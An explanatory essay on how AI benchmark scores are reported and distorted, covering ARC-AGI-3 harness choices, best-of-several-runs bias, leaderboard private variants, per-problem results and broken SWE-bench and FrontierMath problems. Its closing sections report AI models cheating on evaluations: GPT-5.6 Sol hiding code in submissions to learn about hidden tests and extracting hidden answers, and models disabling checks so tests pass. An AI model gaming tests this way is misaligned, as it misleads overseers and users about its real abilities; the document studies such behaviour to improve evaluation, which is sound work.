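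ARC Prize also departed from its stated cost limit. Its policy caps each semi-private run at $10,000, and its leaderboard page says it shows only systems that cost less than that to run. All twelve Astra runs exceeded the cap, and together they cost about $359,000 at retail prices. ARC Prize had run into the limit before, in ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, and had promised a hard maximum for each game. The Astra post doesn't mention an exception. Lifting the cap was sensible if the cap would have cut games short, but a reader comparing Astra with an older model needs to know whether the older model had to stop at $10,000.

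### Why 99.9% against 7.8% was wrong

The comparison that spread after the launch was between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Astra ran with the Provider Adapter and Sol with the official harness, so the 92-point gap reflects differences in both model and harness. TNW, a technology news site, admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage printed the comparison without mentioning the difference in harness.

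The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, a gain of 55 points in about two months, which is still a very large improvement. The other 37 points are the difference between Astra's scores in the two harnesses.

The same comparison can't be made with the adapter, because ARC Prize has published no semi-private score for Sol with retained reasoning and compaction, and OpenAI's 38.3% is for the public games. If Sol gained about as much on the semi-private games as on the public ones, it would have scored between 20% and 35%, depending on whether the gain is a multiple or a fixed number of points. The improvement from Sol to Astra would then be 65 to 80 points with the adapter, larger than with the Standard harness. The mixed comparison therefore overstated the gain under either set of conditions, though the like-for-like figure may understate the gain OpenAI's customers experienced.

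### The argument for one minimal harness

ARC Prize's first reason for a shared harness is that it makes scores comparable. If every model gets the same prompt and the same rules for memory, a difference in score comes from the models. The second is that the benchmark is meant to test whether a system can handle a task nobody prepared it for, as the human testers did. If a harness has built-in strategies for grid games, the score partly reflects the skill of the people who wrote the harness.

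The paper has good evidence for the second reason. ARC Prize hired researchers to write harnesses after seeing three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on all the public games. With a harness from a team at Duke, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize also published a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves.

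*Tycho* (2026) describes a later harness in which the model builds and revises a program that simulates the game, and reports the 100% for Sol on the public games. The researchers compared four versions of the method on those games using Claude Opus 4.8, picked the best, and then ran Sol on the same 25 games. The Sol run is a fair test of whether the method carries over to a second model, but not of whether it works on new games.

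The same harness can affect models unequally, which weakens the comparability argument. A harness that deletes private reasoning hurts a model trained to rely on that reasoning more than a model that writes long visible replies. A ranking under those conditions partly measures how readily models take notes. ARC Prize accepts this to some extent. It says that a future general intelligence should be able to beat the games in the Standard harness, which supplies all the information a game requires and lets the model choose what to write down.

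ARC Prize's policy is to give people and machines the same procedure. Its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, but they did remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. So in a test of how quickly a player learns, letting a model keep its reasoning between moves is closer to the conditions the human testers had than discarding it.

The official harness also changed. Around the time of Opus 4.8's result, ARC Prize rewrote the default prompt to explicitly invite the model to carry context forward. The original prompt had only included a note that the reply would carry over. Scores from March and September therefore come from slightly different tests, and ARC Prize hasn't published the effect of the change. The harness code is public, and ARC Prize documents how to run it, so someone could measure the effect on the 25 public games.

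### The argument for the developer's own settings

OpenAI argues that every benchmark run measures a model together with the tester's choices about memory, prompts and API settings. It trains and deploys its models to keep their reasoning. A test that discards the reasoning measures a configuration that hardly any ChatGPT or Codex user encounters, so scores from the production settings are more useful to people choosing a product.

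This describes well what customers get. The adapter runs cost less than the Standard ones, so OpenAI did not raise the score by spending more than any customer would. The result also did not depend on an extreme effort setting.

Critics have also called the adapter unfair because of who can use it. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes it as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW points out that any developer can call the documented features it uses. Both are partly right, because any paying customer can switch the features on, but only for OpenAI's models. Anthropic would need an adapter for Claude's features, and ARC Prize now allows for that.

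It is hard to decide how closely a test should match users' conditions. Codex users have retained reasoning, compaction and a place to run code, so if the test should match what they have, Astra should have been able to run code too. ARC Prize did try Astra in PRO-LONG, a research harness with a code sandbox, where it wrote maze solvers and simulators for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of a model and its tools, because the human testers had no such help.

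Chollet's rule allows only general settings that nobody made for the benchmark, but vendors have an incentive to describe their harness as general. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5 with the minimal harness that Strands' customers use. But the code in the post borrows its tools from PRO-LONG and writes each game board to a file for the model to search, so while the loop may be general, somebody adapted the parts around it to these games. The post also compares 99.95% with Opus 5's official 30.16%. The Strands run covered 25 games, the size of the public set, while the official score is for the semi-private set, so the problems probably differ as well as the harness.

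### Publishing both

ARC Prize decided to report results from both harnesses from September onwards and to label each result, because the harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness measures how models compare under the same minimal interface, and the adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it.

The newest results support this choice. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores that ARC Prize released on 4 December. The article is from a small technology site, but its adapter figures match those on ARC Prize's own pages.

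| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points in the Standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 2 with the adapters. The adapter scores are now too close to the ceiling to distinguish the models, while the Standard scores span 31 points. A lab tracking progress on these games will learn more from the Standard harness, even if its conditions are artificial. A company choosing a product can conclude from the adapter scores that any of the four would do.

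ARC Prize has been less careful in its summary table. *Results* has one column for ARC-AGI-3 and doesn't name the harness. It lists Standard scores for GPT-5.6 (7.78%) and Claude Opus 5 (30.16%) but an adapter score for Gemini 4 Argon (97.46%). The 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 must also come from an adapter if its Standard score is 81.2%. Comparing models by this column repeats the mistake the press made in September. For some models, readers can't tell which kind of score is listed. Claude Sonnet 5.5's 72.44% would put it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra if it is a Standard score, but far behind every model in the table above if it is an adapter score.

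### The best of several runs

Astra's 99.9% score has a second problem, unrelated to the harness. It is the highest of six adapter scores, and OpenAI notes in its launch post that its scores are the maximum at any effort level. The best of several noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck, and the size of that bias can be estimated.

Suppose a model is equally good at six effort settings, with a true score of 80% at each, and that luck moves each run up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points. Some runs will come out at 78% and others at 82%. A developer who publishes the highest will on average publish about 82.5%, because the expected maximum of six independent draws from a normal distribution is 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. The bias grows with the number of runs:

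| Runs to choose from | Expected excess, in standard deviations | Excess if the noise is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Noise of 2 points is realistic. TNW reports that OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. With that much noise, a developer who ran one setting would score 2.5 points lower on average than a rival who had an equally good model but ran six settings and reported the best score. Companies often advertise leads of that size.

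The bias shrinks when the settings really differ. Astra's Standard scores rise from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum, so most of the advantage of the best setting is real. Its adapter scores look much more like the invented case. They average 98.3%, with a standard deviation of about one point, and the best, 99.9%, came at high effort rather than at either of the two higher settings. The best of six such runs would be expected to exceed the average by about 1.3 points, and the 99.9% exceeds it by 1.6. An error of this size is small next to the 37-point gap between the harnesses, but it is about as large as the gaps between the leading models' adapter scores.

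Picking the best run for each claim can also combine results from different runs. OpenAI's launch post quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, saying that Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. That figure comes from the adapter run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6%, the score given in OpenAI's embargoed draft. The 99.9% score comes from the run at high effort.

ARC Prize's table lets a reader see all of this because it gives every setting. Its single-run policy stops anyone from repeating a setting until the result looks good, but it leaves all of that run's luck in the score. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports its own ARC-AGI-3 experiments more cautiously. It gives the mean over repeated runs, lists each run in an appendix, and warns that one mean being higher than another does not establish statistical significance. A developer can also choose the setting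 that scores best on the public games and then report its score on the hidden ones, where any luck that helped it get chosen doesn't carry over.

### Private variants and Llama 4

A developer can choose among versions of a model as well as among settings. The best-documented case involves LMArena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to rate each model, and companies quote their models' ranks in launch posts.

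Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that LMArena had let a few large companies test many unreleased variants in private and publish only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025. Singh and colleagues also submitted identical copies of one model, and the copies received ratings far enough apart that other models ranked between them.

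If 27 variants were equally good, the top-rated one would be expected to score two standard deviations too high. Real variants differ in quality, and trying many versions before keeping the best is ordinary product development. But the published rating is biased when it is based on the same votes that picked the winner. Votes cast after publication reduce the bias because they played no part in the choice, but by then the launch headlines have already appeared. LMArena disputed the paper's account.

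When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced that Llama 4 Maverick had an LMArena rating of 1417, which put it in second place. The rating belonged to a chat version tuned for conversation, which the announcement called experimental, and not to the model that developers could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the tested version was customised to appeal to human voters. When LMArena added the downloadable version, that model ranked 32nd. According to TNW, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged the results.

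## Per-problem results

A developer that names the model version, the harness and the number of runs behind a score has still published only a total. Per-problem results are the outcomes that add up to that total. In their smallest useful form they are a table with one row for every attempt and four columns: an identifier for the problem, the number of the attempt, the outcome and the cost. A few rows for the invented model that scored 76% might look like this:

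| Problem | Attempt | Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 041 | 1 | correct | $0.31 |
| 041 | 2 | wrong answer | $0.28 |
| 041 | 3 | correct | $0.35 |
| 042 | 1 | timed out | $1.90 |

The outcome column needs more than two possible entries, so that readers can decide for themselves how to count refusals and lost connections.

The table contains neither the problems nor the answers, so a benchmark's owner can publish it without spoiling the test. It is also far smaller than the transcripts, which record everything the model read, wrote and did. Three attempts at 100 problems make 300 rows, while the transcripts would come to about 17 million tokens at the 56,000 tokens per attempt that o3 used on ARC-AGI-1.

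### Recounting the score

The simplest use of the table is to recalculate the score under a different rule. For example, a buyer who will pay at most $1 per problem can count any success that cost more as a failure. ARC Prize relied on task-level outcomes when it decided to keep the released o3's 82% result off its leaderboard.

Per-problem results also let a reader see which problems are missing. SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests models on 500 bug reports from open-source Python projects. The model gets a project's code and a report, and its fix counts as correct if it passes tests that the model never sees. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives GPT-5 a score of 74.9%, which omits 23 of the 500 problems, whose solutions did not reliably pass on the company's systems. A footnote lists all 23 by identifier.

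A score of 74.9% on 477 problems is equivalent to solving 357.3 of them. GPT-5's score on all 500 would be 71.5% if it failed the 23 omitted problems and 76.1% if it solved them. No whole number of problems out of 477 rounds to 74.9%, so the figure is probably an average over several runs, though the post doesn't give the number of runs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* includes a similar calculation for that earlier model, whose score falls from 54.6% to 52.1% if the missing problems count as failures. OpenAI didn't repeat the calculation for GPT-5.

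In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it had fixed the technical issue and would report on all 500 problems from then on. Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* gives GPT-5's score in that announcement as 72.8%, or 364 problems. If GPT-5 did as well as before on the other 477, it solved about 7 of the 23 omitted problems, or 29%, compared with 75% of the rest. The omitted problems were therefore probably harder than average for it, although a new run or a changed setup could account for part of the 2.1-point drop.

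OpenAI used the same 477 problems for its other models, and GPT-5's 5.8-point lead over o3 shrinks only to 5.5 points if both models fail the other 23, so the omission doesn't look like cherry-picking. The choice of problems matters more for comparisons between companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, points out in *SWE-bench Verified* that Anthropic used 489 problems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models.

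Epoch AI also leaves out 16 problems because they don't run reliably on its machines, but it calculates how much this could change scores. Without those 16, GPT-5 Mini's score on a public SWE-bench leaderboard would go from 59.9% to 59.8%. The largest possible effect is 3.2 points, for a model that solved everything else and none of the 16. Epoch AI thinks the real effect is far smaller because at least one run on that leaderboard had solved 11 of them. Both the GPT-5 Mini figure and the count of 11 require results for individual problems.

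### Comparing two models problem by problem

Suppose model A solves 76 of 100 problems and model B solves 70. Whether A's lead is likely to be luck depends on how far the two lists of solved problems overlap, which nobody can tell from the totals. Here are two possibilities:

| | Nested | Scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Both models solve | 70 | 58 |
| Only A solves | 6 | 18 |
| Only B solves | 0 | 12 |
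| Neither solves | 24 | 12 |
| Totals for A and B | 76 and 70 | 76 and 70 |
| p-value, exact paired test | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Standard error of the 6-point lead | 2.4 points | 5.4 points |

The exact paired test, also called McNemar's exact test, uses only the problems on which the models disagree. If the models were equally good, each of these problems would be like a fair coin toss between them. In the nested case, A wins all six. The chance of that is 1 in 64, and B would have the same chance of winning all six, so the p-value is 2/64, or 0.03. In the scattered case, A wins 18 of 30, and a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven 36% of the time. Most statisticians would see some evidence that A is better in the nested case and hardly any in the scattered one.

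With totals of 76 and 70, the number of problems that both A and B solved could be anywhere from 46 to 70, which gives p-values from about 0.5 down to 0.03. If B had solved one problem that A failed, with the totals unchanged, the smallest p-value would rise to 0.07, because the split would be seven to one.

Ordinary error bars don't solve this. The 95% intervals, about 68% to 84% for A and 61% to 79% for B, overlap so heavily that a reader would probably call the result a tie, even in the nested case. The bars are wide mostly because another set of 100 problems might have been easier or harder, but that affects both models and largely cancels when they take the same test. Someone who has only the totals must treat the two results as independent, which gives a standard error of 6.3 points for the lead, too large in both cases. The same limitation applies to o3's 22-point lead over Jeremy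 Berman's program on ARC-AGI-1, though ARC Prize has released o3's task data, which is half of what a paired test would need.

The test is also limited because it uses only one outcome per model per problem. If A and B each solve some problems only occasionally, part of the disagreement between them is noise that could change on a second run. Running each problem several times and comparing success rates reduces this noise.

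### Variation between runs

The invented model attempted each of the 100 problems three times, with mixed results on 24 of them. Its 76% score depends partly on luck in how a particular attempt went and partly on luck in which problems the benchmark's makers happened to write, and the repeated attempts make it possible to separate the two.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular problems in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the problems that a benchmark of that kind might have included. The first kind of luck affects both, but the second matters only when the question is about generalized accuracy.

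For the invented model, the variance of a single outcome is 0.76 × 0.24, or 0.182. The three attempts give a variance of 1/3 on each of the 24 problems where results differed and zero on the rest, which averages to 0.080. That is the part due to chance between attempts. The remaining 0.102 comes from some problems being harder than others. The standard errors follow:

| What the score is meant to measure | One attempt per problem | Three attempts per problem |
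|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 2.8 points | 1.6 points |
| Generalized accuracy | 4.3 points | 3.6 points |

The usual formula, which needs only the total, gives an error of 4.3 points. That is correct for generalized accuracy with one attempt per problem, but much too large for benchmark accuracy. Extra attempts reduce the error in generalized accuracy less, because even unlimited attempts at the same 100 problems would leave an error of 3.2 points. A developer who claims, based on 100 problems, that its model is good at mathematics in general should report the larger error, the one for generalized accuracy.

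Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks and fitted a generalized linear mixed model to the results. In its simplest form, this method gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them. Because it estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, it needs every model's outcome on every question. It gave similar scores to plain averaging with narrower error bars, but required more assumptions about the data. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, warns leaderboard readers that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

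The estimates of difficulty are useful in themselves. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, chemistry was particularly difficult for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to what the models found hard. Either people and models find different things difficult or the labels are wrong, and a benchmark's maker would want to know which. On another benchmark, a group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one on reading small tables and one on judging whether arguments are valid. Their results on the table task varied less between runs of the same question than on the logic task, but more between questions.

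Two models that both score 76% on a 100-problem benchmark can differ in how useful they are. One might always fail the same 24 problems, and its owner could send problems of that type to a person. The other might solve each problem 76% of the time, so nobody would know in advance which answers to check. Over five attempts, it would get only about 25 of the 100 problems right every time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports on 14 models that researchers there ran five times on each task. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while an overall measure of reliability, which includes consistency between runs, barely improved. The researchers call the findings preliminary because they cover few benchmarks. The NIST draft already suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item, and the researchers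 want it to ask for the variation between runs as well.

### Finding broken problems

Per-problem results can also help find faults in the benchmark itself. If every strong model fails a problem, the problem may be very hard, or its answer key may be wrong. Epoch AI found 85 problems in SWE-bench Verified that none of the top five submissions on the leaderboard had solved, and checked 40 of them by hand. Fourteen were invalid, and from that rate Epoch AI estimated that about 6% of the benchmark was faulty.

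OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs of the benchmark. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the review found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 49 of the problems, the tests require details of the solution that the bug report never mentions. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix fails if it gives that function any other name. In another 26, the tests check for features beyond those in the bug report. One bug report describes a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a code change that repaired three.

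The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, and the 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, and if no honest solver could pass the flawed problems, the ceiling would be 83.6%. A chart on which the best models level off at about 80% would then mostly show the limits of the test. Because OpenAI chose problems that o3 failed, however, it could find tests that reject good fixes but was unlikely to find tests that accept bad ones.

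Surprising successes are also a clue to contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which suggested that the solutions were in its training data. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem's wording, for some problems. OpenAI published examples but not a rate, so outsiders can't tell how much contamination raised each model's score. With a list of the affected problems and each model's result on every problem, they could recalculate the scores with the affected problems excluded.

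OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, then judged 200 of them to be broken, while a separate team of software engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

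The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The top model passed 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. On the engineers' count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 105. Some of these may have tests that are too lenient, which the engineers chose as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. On others, a model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it from training. Nobody can say how much of the rise was real progress without seeing which tasks each model passed.

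FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, needed even more repairs. Epoch AI had once estimated, from second reviews of a random sample, that about 5% of the problems contained an error. In May 2026, a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version, released on 12 June, fixed 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

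Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. So the errors undermined claims such as "this model solves 30% of research-level problems" more than claims that one model beats another.

FrontierMath is weaker evidence for publishing per-problem results than the SWE-bench cases, because Epoch AI had the problems and could review them itself. Outsiders with only a list of problem identifiers could not have done this. But a total score on the old version can't be converted into one on the new version, and per-problem results would let readers compare an old model with a new one on the 203 problems that didn't change. Readers could also check for effects of a conflict of interest. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it, and per-problem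 results would show whether its models do better on that subset than on the rest, relative to other companies' models.

Broken problems can distort measures other than accuracy. A model looks overconfident when it confidently gives the right answer to a problem whose answer key is wrong. When the Princeton researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer-service benchmark, nearly all the models scored better at predicting their own failures.

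### The risk of fitting to a hidden test

The strongest reason to withhold per-problem results is that developers could use them to tune a model to a test that is supposed to stay hidden. A total from 0 to 100 carries less than 7 bits of information, while a list of 100 right-or-wrong outcomes carries up to 100 bits. On a hidden test of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, a developer that sees every outcome can get the full answer key in three submissions by answering A to everything, then B, then C. A developer that sees only totals can still work out the key by changing one answer at a time, but that may take about 200 submissions.

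Few benchmarks for leading models are that easy to exploit, but subtler versions of the problem exist. In the scattered case, model A solves 76 problems and model B solves 12 that A misses, for a combined 88. A developer that owns both models and knows which 12 these are could write a rule that sends similar problems to B. If the rule reflects something general, such as B being better at geometry, the gain is real. If it depends on quirks of those 12 problems, the score can rise towards 88 without any benefit outside the test.

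The argument applies mainly when an independent tester holds the problems and reports results to developers. It doesn't apply to self-reported results, because a developer that runs a benchmark itself already has every outcome. Its rivals can usually get the problems too, as with SWE-bench Verified.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme announced in July 2026 in which NIST tests models on data that developers never see. This keeps the problems out of the training data, but a developer can still learn about them through repeated submissions, so the tester also has to decide how much detail to send back and how often.

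### Dangerous subjects and the work of publishing

Some benchmarks measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. An attacker could use a list of the problems a model solved to learn which steps it can help with. The concern is greater where the developer tested the model without its usual safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, because ordinary users can't easily run that test themselves. Opaque identifiers don't help if the problems are public, since anyone could match identifiers to problems by running another model on them and comparing which ones each model solved.

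For such tests, developers can reasonably publish totals for broad categories and give the full table to government evaluators. But the concern applies to a small part of what they report, so it doesn't justify withholding outcomes on mathematics problems or on bugs in open-source software.

The effort of publishing per-problem results is a weaker objection. The harness has to record an outcome for every problem to calculate a score, so the data already exists. Even OpenAI's 64 runs on 500 problems would make only 32,000 rows. Developers would still have to check and document the table and answer questions from people who find something odd, but a shared format such as the one in *Every Eval Ever* (2026) would reduce some of that work. They may be more worried about embarrassment, since a rival could pick out the easiest problem a model failed and put it in an advertisement.

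### Anonymous identifiers, delays and limits

A benchmark's owner can give each hidden problem a random code, which must be the same for every model to allow paired comparisons. Readers could then compare models problem by problem, recount totals, spot omissions and measure variation between runs without seeing the problems. The order of the rows should be unrelated to the order in which the tester sent the problems, or a developer that logged the requests could match codes to problems. Outsiders could not diagnose a broken problem, but they could still notice that no model has ever solved it and tell the owner.

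A limit on submissions isn't enough by itself to protect a hidden test. In the multiple-choice example, the developer could extract the whole answer key with three submissions, and no sensible limit is much lower than that. If the results were listed under anonymous codes in shuffled order, the developer would learn only how many questions have A, B or C as the answer, and would have a list of codes it couldn't match to the questions.

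It is safer still for the owner to wait until it retires a set of problems before publishing the table, because it then has nothing left to protect. But a table published next year doesn't help a customer choosing between two models this month. An owner that prefers to wait could run the paired test itself and publish, for each pair of models, how many problems only the first solved and how many only the second solved. For A and B, those counts would be 18 and 12, or 6 and 0, and a reader could do the test with them alone.

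## Reasoning logs and transcripts

A table of per-problem results shows which problems a model solved, but a reader needs the record of the run to see how it solved them. Developers seldom publish this record with their launch scores.

### Four kinds of record

People use "reasoning log" loosely for several records that differ in content and in who can read them.

| Record | What it contains | Who usually has it |
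|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Instructions, replies, tool calls, results, errors and any available reasoning | Whoever ran the test |
| Raw reasoning | The text the model generated while thinking | The developer, some outside testers, and anyone who runs an open-weight model |
| Reasoning summary | A shorter, rewritten account of that text | Paying customers |
| Unreadable reasoning state | The raw reasoning in encrypted form, which lets the model pick up where it stopped | Customers can store it, but only the provider can decrypt it |

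Suppose a model fixes a bug in a calendar program. The full transcript would include the bug report, every command the model ran and every test that failed. The raw reasoning might run to 4,000 words, most of them about ideas the model dropped. A summary might read, "The model checked how the program reads dates and found a leap-year error." The unreadable state would be a long string of random-looking characters.

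Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, ask testers to record the grader's input, rubric and decision along with the model's answer. They warn that it can be hard to reconstruct the input a model received, because its instructions may come from the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the raw reasoning of their main commercial models from ordinary customers. By 2025 all three offered summaries and an encrypted state through their APIs, while DeepSeek and other open-weight developers released models whose reasoning anyone can read in full. Customers don't always get even a summary, and ARC Prize received no reasoning from GPT-5.5 in its default tests.

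Outside testers sometimes see more of a model's reasoning than the public does. OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes raw reasoning from Sol and from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

When full transcripts of benchmark runs are public, the leaderboard's owner has usually published them. SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, have all started to do this.

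### What ARC Prize found in 160 replays

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. These scores don't explain why both models failed almost completely, so ARC Prize studied 160 replays from the public games for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Its staff wrote a winning strategy for each game, had the coding agents Codex and Claude Code compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and then checked the findings by hand.

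Most often, a model noticed what a control did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned by its fourth move that one key rotated a bucket and by its sixth that another dipped the bucket in paint, but it never worked out that it should turn the bucket to match a target picture before dipping it. Both models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a game about combining keys as a version of Breakout.

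Some of the successes were accidental. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. That level could be completed despite the mistake, but the next one required pushing shapes into place, and the model never recovered. Someone with only the level results would have assumed that it understood the first level.

The two models also failed differently. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory, often a wrong one, and stuck to it. GPT-5.5 came up with more ideas, including correct ones, but didn't commit to them. In a game about mirrored movement, it named the mirror effect, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi.

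The results are not fully comparable because GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning by default, so ARC Prize ran it in a separate "analysis mode" that prompts a model to describe its thinking. This may have increased the number of doubts in its output. ARC Prize also doesn't report how many replays showed each kind of failure.

Another possible explanation for GPT-5.5's wandering is that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. A model without its earlier reasoning might well keep reopening settled questions. So the replays are good evidence of what GPT-5.5 did, but weaker evidence that the model itself was the cause.

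### METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

For Sol, METR found that the result depended mostly on how it treated cheating. METR gives models software tasks and knows how long each takes a skilled person. It then estimates the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) calculated Sol's horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
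|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

All three estimates come from the same runs, and the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task rules out. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated on the same harness.

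The estimates differ so much because a strong model's estimate depends most on the longest tasks. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of those tasks, so the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

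Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict how a model will behave elsewhere, and that a success that depends on a flaw in the test may not be repeated if the test changes slightly. Some people would still count finding a loophole as real ability, and so take the estimate of over 270 hours seriously. I see no reason to treat such a success as evidence of ordinary software skill, though it is some evidence of skill at breaking into systems.

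A per-problem table isn't enough on its own, because a cheating attempt that passes the tests is marked "correct" unless someone reads the transcripts. METR's highest figure came from counting such attempts as correct.

### Searching transcripts for cheating

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, built an AI tool to search the transcripts of its own past tests. In December 2025 Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, reported how often models had solved a problem by cheating:

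| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of logs with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs on the web | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the tests would pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (exploiting known software flaws) | Crashed the server instead of using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

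These shares are lower bounds, since the tool may have missed cases. An error of 0.3 points is negligible compared with the other uncertainties in a benchmark score, but 4.8 points is as large as many of the leads that companies advertise. The shares also combine all of CAISI's logs, so one model could have cheated often while several others hardly ever did.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* measures attempts to cheat rather than successful cheating. Every model AISI tested on security tasks sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and it knows of no successful cheating that has inflated those results.

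CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how CAISI developed its tool for detecting cheating. CAISI began with AI reviewers that flagged too much, had people check what they flagged, and tightened the instructions. It then combined the verdicts of several reviewer models. On the security puzzles, the reviewers kept flagging legitimate solutions as cheating until CAISI gave them the intended solutions for comparison.

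CAISI also learned from other testers' public transcripts that they were running SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while it had been running the benchmark with access. The benchmark's documentation didn't specify a preferred setting. When somebody found that models could read the future fix for a bug in a project's version history, outsiders went back through the public logs on the SWE-bench leaderboard to check which results were affected.

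*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a joint paper by CAISI, UK AISI and other testers, sets out how to build and check tools for analyzing transcripts. CAISI describes the paper in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. The paper uses a run of Cybench's 40 challenges as a worked example, and its case studies use Inspect Scout, a free tool that UK AISI built with Meridian Labs. *Transect* (2026) adds a way to review very long runs with Inspect Scout, but reviewers can still see only the events that the software recorded during the run.

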